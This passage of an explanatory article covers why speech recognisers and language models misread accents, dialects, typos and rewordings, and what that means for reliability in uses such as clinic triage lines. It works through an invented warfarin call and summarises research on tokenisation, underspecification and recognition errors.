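# Why neural networks misread varied speech and writing, and what that means for reliability

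## From a user's words to a recorded fact

Speech and language systems turn what a person says or types into a transcript, an answer or an entry in a record that other people or programs can use. Most now run on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from many examples. One kind of neural network, a speech recogniser, turns audio into text. Another, a language model, learns to predict text, and the same training lets it answer questions or extract facts from a passage.

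People give these systems the same information in many forms. They choose different words, speak with different accents, misspell things, and leave out details or add extra ones. Another person usually still understands them, but neural networks often give different results for inputs that mean the same thing. This matters most when somebody acts on the result.

Clinic phone lines are one such place. Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that Amazon's cloud business now offers clinics software that answers patients' calls by itself, books appointments and takes prescription refill requests. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute, in North Carolina, is putting a voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight sites. In a pilot, the share of calls going straight to a triage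 nurse fell by nearly two-thirds.

Suppose a caller tells such a line, "I stopped taking the warfarin Tuesday." (This call and its variants below are invented.) Warfarin slows blood clotting. The clinic needs the drug's name, its status (stopped) and the date (Tuesday). Each is a critical fact, meaning a detail that could alter a decision if it were lost or changed.

### Two ways to build the system

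The usual design in medicine chains two networks. The first, the recogniser, receives the sound wave. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, measures the energy at different pitches in a 25-millisecond window and repeats this every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Its encoder condenses these measurements, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. Two seconds of speech might give the encoder about 200 sets of measurements, from which the decoder should produce six words.

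The language model receives those words, along with instructions from the developer and perhaps some of the patient's chart. It produces a completed record or a reply, which another program may read aloud. The model does not normally receive the caller's tone of voice. It also normally receives only the more likely word, even when the recogniser gave "stopped" and "started" almost equal probability. *AuRA* (2026) describes the transcript in this design as a bottleneck between speech and language.

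In their review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026) found 19 studies from 2022 to 2025 that combined a speech recogniser with a language model for a medical task. Just over half used Whisper, typically with a general-purpose language model that researchers guided with written instructions rather than retraining. Alabbad and Alhoshan warn that the language model can amplify the recogniser's mistakes.

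*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tested how much transcription errors hurt question answering. Three people read aloud 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages, Google's recogniser transcribed the recordings, and the transcripts went to question-answering models. In one question, the recogniser transcribed "Lama", the Buddhist teacher, as "llama". BERT's score fell from 84.7 to 67.1 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer. RoBERTa, which had scored almost the same as BERT on the clean text, fell only to 73.6. Current models are far stronger than either, so the size of the drop probably does not carry over. The same problem remains, though, because a language model can sometimes repair a bad transcript from context but has no recording to check it against.

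The alternative is a single model that takes the audio directly and produces the answer or the record. In principle this avoids the bottleneck. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, writes the possible gain as

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct output, and I the mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With an accurate transcript of the warfarin call the difference is close to zero, because the facts are all in the words. If the recogniser writes "started" for "stopped", the audio still holds the fact and the transcript has lost it. Here a single model has room to do better.

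The models that Billa tested made little use of that room. For each of three audio models, Billa paired Whisper with the same language model the audio model used, then compared the results example by example. On sorting news stories into four topics, the audio model Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its Whisper pairing (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against about 33% by chance. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the errors came from the language model and better audio processing would not have helped.

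Another audio model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed much less with its matching chained system, so the pattern doesn't hold for every audio model. But when Billa erased the parts of either model's internal activity that predict text, accuracy fell to almost nothing, which suggests that both relied on something like an internal transcript. Background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered the strongest chained system's accuracy by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across three tasks, and the audio models' accuracy by 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks.

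Most of these models were small, the one large commercial system is now old, and the voices in these tests were synthetic, so the figures don't reliably predict performance for the best audio models of late 2026 or for callers with strong accents. They are still evidence that a system with no visible transcript can make transcription errors.

Errors are also easier to trace in the chained design than in a single model. A clinic can store the transcript, and if the record wrongly contains "started", somebody can look up which stage went wrong. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the chained design when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable.

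Some products combine these designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live handles the spoken conversation itself and passes reasoning to a separate model. If the developer chooses to run that second model, it works from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes. Transcription errors can therefore still affect the reasoning, though the caller would not notice that a transcript was used.

### Accent, dialect, register

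An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Two callers may say "warfarin" with different vowels and mean the same tablet. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, and often its own accent. "Ain't took" is an example of dialect grammar. Linguists regard such varieties as complete languages with their own rules, so the phrase is correct in the caller's dialect even if a system fails on it. Register is the style that a situation calls for. A nurse recording the same event might type "pt self-d/c'd warfarin Tues", which nobody would say on the phone.

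The distinction helps locate faults. A typed message carries no accent, so if a system fails on typed dialect, the recogniser cannot be the cause. In a phone call, accent and dialect usually occur together, so either stage may be the cause. Jurafsky and Martin note that recognition is easier when the speaker uses a variety that was in the training data.

Equivalent wordings are inputs that differ in form but should lead to the same answer or the same recorded facts. Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on what the record is for, as the invented call shows.

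| Caller's words | Drug | Status | Date | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped taking the warfarin Tuesday" | warfarin | stopped | Tuesday | record it |
| "Ain't took my warfarin since Tuesday" | warfarin | stopped | Tuesday | record the same facts |
| "Off the blood thinners since Tuesday" | not stated | stopped | Tuesday | ask which drug |
| "I started taking the warfarin Tuesday" | warfarin | started | Tuesday | record a different status |

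The "ain't took" caller gives the same three facts as the original, so the two wordings are equivalent for this record. But "I stopped" suggests a decision, while "ain't took" might mean that the tablets ran out. If the record had a field for the reason, the system would have to ask. Neither caller makes clear whether Tuesday's dose was the last one taken or the first one missed, so the system should ask both callers any follow-up question about that.

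"Blood thinners," by contrast, is an everyday name for a group of drugs that includes warfarin. If the patient's chart lists warfarin and no other blood thinner, a system could fill in the name and would usually be right. Part of the danger is that a habit of guessing is hard to notice when the guesses are usually right. It is safer to ask, "Is that the warfarin?" In its sample instructions for the model behind GPT-Live, OpenAI likewise tells the model to ask for a needed detail that is still unclear and not to guess.

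### Staying the same and changing

To handle the inputs in the table, the system must give the same output when only the form of the input changes, and a different output when one small word changes the meaning. "I stopped" and "ain't took" call for the same record even though they share no words. "Stopped" and "started" look and sound fairly alike, but they call for opposite records.

A test of whether a system's output stays the same across wordings means little without a test of whether it changes when the meaning does. A system that wrote "warfarin, stopped, Tuesday" after every call would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList testing method, includes both kinds of test. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo, and expects the same output. In a directional expectation test, the tester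 makes a change that should matter and expects the output to change in a particular way. Both tests compare two outputs of the same system, so they don't require a correct answer for every input and are easy to run in large numbers. However, a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) quantifies the same idea for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the score changes, on average, when the caption is only reworded, and how often the true caption scores higher than one with a wrong object, colour or number. Chance would give 50% on the second measure.

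Training a network to ignore changes that don't matter can make it miss changes that do. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examined networks that read handwritten digits after training to ignore small changes to the image. Some of them kept their answer even when the change had turned the digit into something that people would label differently. This result may not carry over to speech, and the paper also argues that adding altered examples to the training data may help networks both ignore the changes that don't matter and notice those that do. Still, anyone who trains a system to ignore differences of wording should check that it notices words that change the meaning, such as "not".

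Wordings close to negation seem especially likely to change a model's answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested how models that answer questions about medical images respond to reworded questions. Rewordings such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed the models' answers 25–35% of the time, more than any other kind, even though the right answer stayed the same. Swapping one term for another changed answers least often.

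In speech, the small words may not reach the language model. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reviewed 32 studies of speech recognition for clinical notes. Recognisers often had trouble with drug names, numbers and abbreviations. Those from Google and Amazon got "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong in over 90% of cases, mostly by dropping or distorting them, though "uh-uh" may be a patient's whole answer to "Are you still taking it?" Radiology reports had "one" where the doctor had said "none".

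### Counting wrong words

The standard score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate. A person writes down what the speaker actually said, and a program finds the smallest number of word changes that turns this into the recogniser's version. Then

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (words actually spoken)

Jurafsky and Martin work through a phone call in which the speaker said 13 words and the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion. Those 10 errors give an error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. Before counting errors, evaluators usually remove differences they consider harmless, such as "I'm" versus "I am", and they may delete "um" and "uh".

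Error rates depend heavily on the conditions. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures for good systems around 2023–4: 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 11% on phone calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A vendor's low rate may come from read speech, which is a poor guide to how the system will perform on a clinic's phone line. The rate also counts every word equally, so in the warfarin call, mistaking "stopped" for "started" adds 16.7 percentage points, the same as mistaking "the" for "my".

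### When a wrong record does harm

Many errors in these systems do little harm. If a voice command turns on the wrong lamp, the user sees it and tries again. A use is high-stakes when a wrong record looks like a right one, someone acts on it, and the harm is hard to undo. Suppose a patient says they stopped warfarin on Tuesday, and the system records "Warfarin, started Tuesday." The entry looks normal, so a nurse who reads it has no reason to ring the patient about the risk of a clot. If a clot forms, correcting the entry will not reverse it. Ambulance dispatch is also high-stakes, because the system can confuse two similar street names and send the ambulance to the wrong one.

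*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) classifies the uses of medical voice agents by task. Scheduling and billing are low-risk, reminders and preventive outreach are moderate-risk, and medical advice, triage and decision support are high-risk. These categories are a sensible guide to how much testing a product needs before launch, but they are less helpful for individual calls because callers don't always keep to the task. Someone who calls to move an appointment may mention that they have stopped taking their warfarin, and the call then contains a critical fact even though the product is classed as low-risk.

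Kayser reports that Amazon's answer to this is to have its agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent calls to staff. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the software has to detect urgency from words it may have transcribed incorrectly. If "stopped" has become "started", the text contains no sign that the call is urgent.

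## Why a language model's answer depends on wording

Even if the speech recogniser gets every word right, the clinic's language model can fill in one record correctly and another wrongly when one caller says "I stopped taking the warfarin Tuesday" and another says "Ain't took my warfarin since Tuesday". Researchers have found several causes, and more than one can contribute to the same error.

### Training scores each wording separately

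In the first stage of training, a language model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ is the model's parameters, x_t is the actual next token, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. The loss is low when the model gave these actual next tokens high probabilities. Each probability depends on the exact string before the token.

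A later stage uses examples of the wanted behaviour, such as a caller's words x paired with the correct record y. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the goal of this stage as making

Σ log p_θ(y | x)

as large as possible. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Those rewards also add up one input at a time. Nothing in any of these sums compares the outputs for two related inputs.

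In a made-up example, model A gives the correct record a probability of 0.95 for the "I stopped" caller and 0.40 for the "ain't took" caller, while model B gives it 0.62 for both. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and 0.95 × 0.40 and 0.62 × 0.62 both come to about 0.38. The two models therefore get practically the same score, although A works far better for one caller than for the other.

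Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that would separate them. They define a consistency function φ, which is 0 if the outputs for two inputs are related as they should be and −1 if they are not. For equivalent wordings, the outputs should be the same record. Training would then maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where x₁ and x₂ are the two wordings, y₁ and y₂ are the records the model produces for them, E is the average over those records, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If "stopped" and "started" are the only possible records, model A gives the two callers different records 59% of the time and model B 47%, so B now scores better. B's figure is still high because the model picks its output at random according to the probabilities. It would contradict itself just as often if the same caller rang twice and used the same words.

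A model can become consistent even without a loss term that rewards consistency. If the training data paired both wordings with the right record often enough, the model with the lowest loss would get both right. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge this way, given a flexible enough model and wide enough data. They argue for adding the term because developers have nearly used up the easily available text and the failures persist. They also warn against using the term alone, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still useless.

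Training with the ordinary loss mostly improves a model's predictions on wordings that are common in the training data. How the model handles rarer wordings depends on how much it carries over from the common ones, and the way software prepares the text can make carrying it over harder.

### How a typo breaks up a word

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number, so a language model receives numbers instead of letters. The model uses each number to look up the token's embedding, a list of values that it learned during training.

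Most recent models use byte-pair encoding to decide what counts as a token. It starts with single bytes (roughly, characters) and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which might be a single token, while "doin" might be split into "do" and "in". Someone who writes the way they speak may therefore give the model two tokens, neither of which is the usual token for the word.

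Typos have the same effect. Suppose a patient types "stoped", and the vocabulary contains "stopped" but not the misspelling. The tokeniser might then produce "st" and "oped" (an invented split, since real ones vary between tokenisers). Although only one letter is missing, the model gets two embeddings that it learned mostly from other words instead of the one for "stopped". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in Turkish. A spacing error in "gün sayısı" (day count) makes the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.2 produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". "Ay" and "ısı" are themselves Turkish words, for "month" and "heat".

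Tokenisers can also split correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokeniser cut into four pieces, and reports that models generally did better on inputs in which every word stayed whole. That comparison cannot show that splitting caused the worse results, though, because the words that get split are mostly rare and so appear less often in training data.

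In a better-controlled test, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, using the same design, sources of training text and starting values. They asked the models simple questions, such as the capital of France, in five languages, along with altered versions that native speakers had written by hand. Typos, scanning errors and similar noise reduced accuracy by an average of 15% of its original level in English and 21% in the other languages. These drops are probably inflated, because the researchers had picked questions that most of the models already answered correctly, so any change was more likely to lower the scores than raise them. This should matter less for comparisons between tokenisers.

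Those comparisons suggest that broken words are only part of the problem. One of the 14 models used a tokeniser that feeds in text byte by byte, so a typo changes only a byte or two of a word. This model lost 4% of its accuracy with English spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11%. With English noise it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%.

Increasing model size helped a little. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokeniser, the average loss across all kinds of change was 26%, 26% and 22%, and most of the improvement was on noise. Commercial-scale models with far more training did only modestly better. Models can also repair some of the damage internally. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites research arguing that a model's early layers reassemble words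 from their fragments.

Wegmann and colleagues found that the best tokeniser settings depend on whether a task requires the model to ignore variation in language or notice it. They trained a series of small models with different settings and tested them on both kinds of task. Judging whether two questions have the same meaning, for example, requires ignoring variation, while judging whether one person wrote two texts requires noticing it. Making every tokeniser ignore spelling could therefore make models worse at the second kind of task.

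Tokenisation also leaves much of the effect of wording unexplained. "Quit" and "stopped" are common enough that most tokenisers probably keep them whole, but a model can still treat them differently.

### Many solutions fit the same examples

*Making AI Meaningful Again* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) describes an older finding about images that helps explain this. Networks recognised objects in photographs partly from the background, since cows usually stand on green grass and cars on grey asphalt. For most photographs of cows, "green background" works about as well as "shaped like a cow", but it fails when the cow is on a road. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this problem in 2020 as shortcut learning, in which a network finds a rule that works on the training examples and similar test examples but isn't the rule people intended.

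Language models also took shortcuts. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2018 experiment in which a system was given a passage saying that John Jacob Astor had given the inventor Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, and that Tesla had spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the system answered correctly, with a confidence of 0.78 out of 1. It gave the same answer with similar confidence when the researchers cut the question down to the word "did", so it could hardly have been relying on what the question meant.

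In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem that they called underspecification, in which the training data don't determine which of many possible solutions a network will learn. This is usually the case. Networks that differ only in their random starting numbers can score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on unusual input. A good average score on standard sentences is therefore weak evidence about how a clinic's model will handle the "ain't took" caller, even if the test was large.

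Systems from 2018 are a poor guide to current ones, but newer models still depend on particular words. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on questions reworded either by substituting synonyms or by keeping the words and changing the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and new sentence structures by 1.64.

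The figure for synonyms probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a well-prepared student might hesitate too. The gap between synonyms and structural changes was much smaller on SQuAD, a test in which the answer appears in a passage and the researchers did not change its wording. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.38 points on that test, and structural changes lowered them by 2.72.

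On the exam, the larger of the 23 models tended to lose more accuracy from synonyms, partly because the smallest models were close to guessing and had few right answers to lose. Size made little difference among the capable models. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost 9.7 points, and one with 235 billion lost 9.4. On SQuAD, the larger models tended to lose less. A model may need the familiar term most when it has to recall the answer from its training.

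### Facts learned in one form

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied how the wording of training text affects a language model's memory. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. They then used a program to write one biography per person, with one sentence for each of the six facts after the name, always in the same order. The program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates for that fact.

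Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch on these biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the other half. Although the model had memorised the biographies of the people in the test and had learned how to answer this kind of question, it got only 9.7% right. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came first after the name in the biographies. It answered 33% of the birth-date questions correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

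Next they changed only the biographies.

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded the same, facts in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, facts in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. They fed in a biography and checked at several points whether a probe could already predict a fact such as the employer. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe's accuracy was about 2% after the name and stayed near that level until just before the employer appeared, when it jumped to nearly 100%. In the model that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right straight after the name.

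So the model with one biography per person had learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works here", rather than linking the employer to Anya. A question that gives only the name leaves out most of what the model needs to produce the answer. Varying the order of the facts keeps the model from depending on that sequence, because the name is then the only thing that always comes before the employer.

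This is also a clear example of underspecification. Both models could reproduce their training text almost perfectly, but one could barely answer questions about it, and no one could have predicted that from how well it reproduced the text.

Other changes to the training data helped as well. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model also became better at answering questions about the rest. When they mixed questions and answers into the training from the start, accuracy reached 86.6% with only one biography per person.

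The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and their training text was far more uniform than the internet. The training text of real models states well-known facts in thousands of wordings. The experiment therefore suggests trouble mainly with facts that appear rarely, or always in the same wording, such as a warning about an uncommon drug that websites copy word for word from the official leaflet. A patient who asks about it in everyday language may get a worse answer than a pharmacist who uses the leaflet's terms.

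### Missing facts and failed recall

When a model gets a question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. A missing fact has to come from more training or from a document supplied with the question. If the model has already stored the fact, rewording the question or giving the model more time to work on it may be enough to fix the error.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, with two phrasings in the article's direction and two in reverse. For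 example, if the article says that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first show there.

The test for storage was more lenient than the test for recall. A fact counted as stored if the model usually succeeded in at least one of the two article tests, but as recalled only if it usually succeeded on all four questions. Any-wording accuracy is likewise more lenient than strict accuracy. By these measures, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without first writing out any reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, the share fell to 11–12%.

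Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited articles but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Nearly all the models also found reverse questions harder, except when they could choose from a list of answers.

A study by Calderon and colleagues seems to contradict much of the evidence above. They compared questions that closely followed an article's wording with more natural phrasings, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. This may be partly because they compared overall performance. If a new phrasing turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, the average hardly changes, even though individual users notice the difference. They also reworded the questions carefully, checked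 that each had a single answer, and used only standard English. Still, the result suggests that competent rephrasing of an ordinary factual question harms a leading model's performance less than one might expect from the exam results with synonyms.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) traces many of the recall errors it studied to a wrong first token, from which the model then had to continue. When given the right first token, the model completed the answer. That hint gives away part of the answer, so some of these successes may be good guesses. The paper therefore tested separately whether models recognise the correct beginning of an answer, and found that they can but rarely find it without help.

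A model that fills in a record from a phone call has less to recall, because the call contains most of the facts. But if the caller uses a brand name for warfarin, the model still has to connect that name with the drug, and whether it does may depend on how common the name is in its training text.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Some critics think these failures have a deeper cause. Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2019 paper that deep neural networks do not capture meaning at all, and that nobody should rely on them alone for critical uses such as running an intensive care unit.

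Landgrebe and Smith argue that people understand sentences by drawing on a great deal of knowledge about objects, causes and other people, some of it inborn. A network, in their account, has only pairs of inputs and outputs, from which it learns correlations. It will therefore fail when the input differs from its training data, and it will not warn the user, because it cannot detect the failure. Even when it works, it gives only the most probable output, which is not enough for tasks that need exactness.

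They gave examples that anyone could try. A reader has to know something about chasing and being chased to work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", and in the same sentence with "quick" instead of "slow". In another example, Google Translate turned a German sentence about a soldier called Mehl into an order for flour to run, because "Mehl" is also the German word for flour.

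The argument no longer describes what networks can do, since current language models easily handle sentences like the one about the cat. Part of the technical case was also wrong at the time. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that the translation system they examined turned each sentence into a single list of 1,024 numbers and so lost the relations between its words. In that design, each token has its own list, and the network's main operation, attention, relates the tokens to one another. They were right that the system translated one sentence at a time and ignored the rest of the text, but current models read long documents whole. The leading models in the study by Calderon and colleagues had also stored nearly all of the facts tested, so networks do not lack prior knowledge when they meet a new task.

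Landgrebe and Smith's point about reliability has lasted better. They listed what a system needs for real use, including robustness to changes in the input and the ability to report when it cannot cope. The experiments with reworded exams show that language models are still not fully robust. On reporting failure, Pres and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were overconfident in their answers, and some in which reinforcement learning made this worse.

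Other researchers still hold a similar view. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which examines how well models grade short written answers, argues that models rely on statistical features of language and not on meaning as people understand it. It cites evidence that models change their output when only the wording changes, and sometimes fail to change it when a small edit alters the meaning. But the studies behind that claim date from 2020 to 2024, so they mostly describe older models.

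Landgrebe and Smith's remedy was to translate text into formal logic, so that a program could use it with hand-built descriptions of the world to draw exact conclusions. That would make the later steps easier to check. But their system first uses neural networks to correct errors in the text and label its grammar. If a network misread a caller's "ain't took", the program would draw exact conclusions from a wrong premise.

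### Evidence of shared meaning inside models

Researchers can now examine Landgrebe and Smith's strongest claim, that networks cannot be modelling meaning, by looking inside the models. If a model responded only to surface patterns, two sentences with the same meaning but no words in common should produce unrelated activity.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so a program can change the alphabet and nothing else. Karne used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic such as diseases or political leaders. For each pair of sentences, Karne divided the number of features that both sentences activated by the number that at least one activated.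 The score ranges from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical features). The table gives averages over all the layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B model.

| What differed between the two sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Language, alphabet and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning as well | 0.13 |

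An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation look almost nothing alike, yet their active features overlapped three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. The overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence that the model represents some of the meaning in a form that does not depend on the words, and it learned to do so without a consistency term in the loss. But the table also shows that the sharing is incomplete, because rewording a sentence within English changed a good part of the active features.

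Karne then selected individual features that responded to the same content in English and Russian, and checked whether they also responded to other versions of the sentence. In a late layer, they did not respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of sentences in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic. Selecting features this way favours English and Russian, so the measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large. This bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where the words are identical. Karne notes that the features failed more often on forms that are probably less common online.

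If frequency is the reason, something similar may happen with dialects, because dialect text is also less predictable to language models than standard text. This is a guess, since Karne did not test dialects. Even if a feature fails to activate, the answer may still be right, because a more general feature may activate instead.

Overlap in a model's activity does not by itself show that the model uses the shared activity. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by altering that activity. The researchers located the activity that handles a grammatical pattern in one language, then tested whether intervening on it had a similar effect in another. Across four models and fifteen languages, they found that the models reuse the same mechanisms from one language to another. The result concerns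 grammar, so it does not establish how models handle the meaning of a patient's message.

This evidence counts against the claim that networks capture no meaning. It fits a weaker version of Landgrebe and Smith's view, in which models do represent meaning, but less dependably for forms they have rarely seen. How much this matters depends on how often it leads to a wrong record, which measuring features cannot show.

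They also reveal little so far about the small words that reverse a meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) leaves open whether models understand operations such as negation or rely on shallow cues. It proposes testing this with pairs of sentences that differ only in such an operation, such as the presence of "not". "I have stopped the warfarin" and "I have not stopped the warfarin" are about the same drug and the same patient, so they could activate nearly all the same features even though they require opposite records.

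## Why speech recognisers mishear some speakers more than others

A clinic's language model has only the transcript to work from, and the quality of the transcript depends partly on who is calling. Recognisers make more errors with some accents and dialects than with others, and more when illness has affected a caller's speech. Some also insert whole sentences where the speaker paused. Much of this results from how a recogniser combines the sound with what it has learned about which words are likely.

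### How a recogniser chooses words

A recogniser's encoder passes its measurements of the sound through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers for every moment using the moments around it. The encoder needs this context because a "t" sounds different before different vowels, and in fast speech it may almost vanish. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped one block of layers at a time in two recognisers. Skipping a middle block changed little, but skipping the last one changed the transcript of nearly every recording. Information about letters also became explicit only in that last block.

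The recogniser then has to turn the encoder's output into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers that do this in three ways. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 has no language model. It gives each character a probability at each moment of the recording and merges the repeats, so an unfamiliar word comes out spelled more or less as it sounds. Whisper's decoder learned to write text from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, and also learned which words tend to follow which. Newer recognisers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, feed the encoder's output into a language model that has already trained on large amounts of text.

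In Whisper and the newer recognisers, the probability of a whole transcript is

p(w₁, …, wₙ | audio) = p(w₁ | audio) × p(w₂ | w₁, audio) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, audio)

where each w is a token. Every factor depends on both the sound and the text so far. If the sound is clear, it mostly decides the next token. If it is faint, noisy or unlike the training recordings, the text so far counts for more.

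Older systems kept the two influences apart, which makes the trade-off easier to see. An acoustic model scored how well the sound fitted a word, a language model scored how likely the word was, and the system chose the text with the highest value of

p(audio | text) × p(text)

Suppose the sound fits "Humboldt" five times as well as "humble", but the language model gives "humble" twenty times the probability (both figures are invented). Combined, these make "humble" four times as likely, so the recogniser outputs it. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) found in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* that commercial recognisers regularly made this mistake with Humboldt, the Californian county where some of the study's speakers lived.

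### What expectations repair and what they break

Speakers of African American English often drop the last consonant of a cluster, as many other people do when they talk fast, so "stopped taking" may sound like "stop taking". The shortened form of a word tends to be one sound away from more words than the full form is. Without its final "t", "test" is one sound away from 21 other words, including "guess" and "ten". Expectations about which word is likely usually help to tell such words apart.

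Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured how well a language model can resolve such cases. They ran old interviews with Black residents of Washington, DC, through wav2vec 2.0, with and without a separate language model. Adding the language model reduced the errors on the words they studied from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of errors in which the recogniser wrote a word one sound away from the correct one fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. These figures overstate the language model's benefit, because Mojarad and Tang had trained it on transcripts that included the same interviews, but one would still expect both to fall. With or without the language model, most of the errors were not simple confusions between words that differ by one sound.

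The same mechanism can replace an unusual sentence with a common one. In one of the recordings that Ginjala and colleagues used, a speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys". Whisper large-v3 transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The transcript is fluent and more natural than the original, so a reader would have no reason to suspect an error. Another speaker's "Kimberley Macdonald" became "kim ming mc-donnell".

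Recognisers make the most errors on names, because names may appear rarely or never in their training data. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested 19 systems on African-accented English, including people's names, numbers and financial voice commands such as transferring $500 to a bank account. The table gives word error rates for five of them.

| System | Names | Numbers | Financial commands |
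|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 73.1% | 18.1% | 31.6% |
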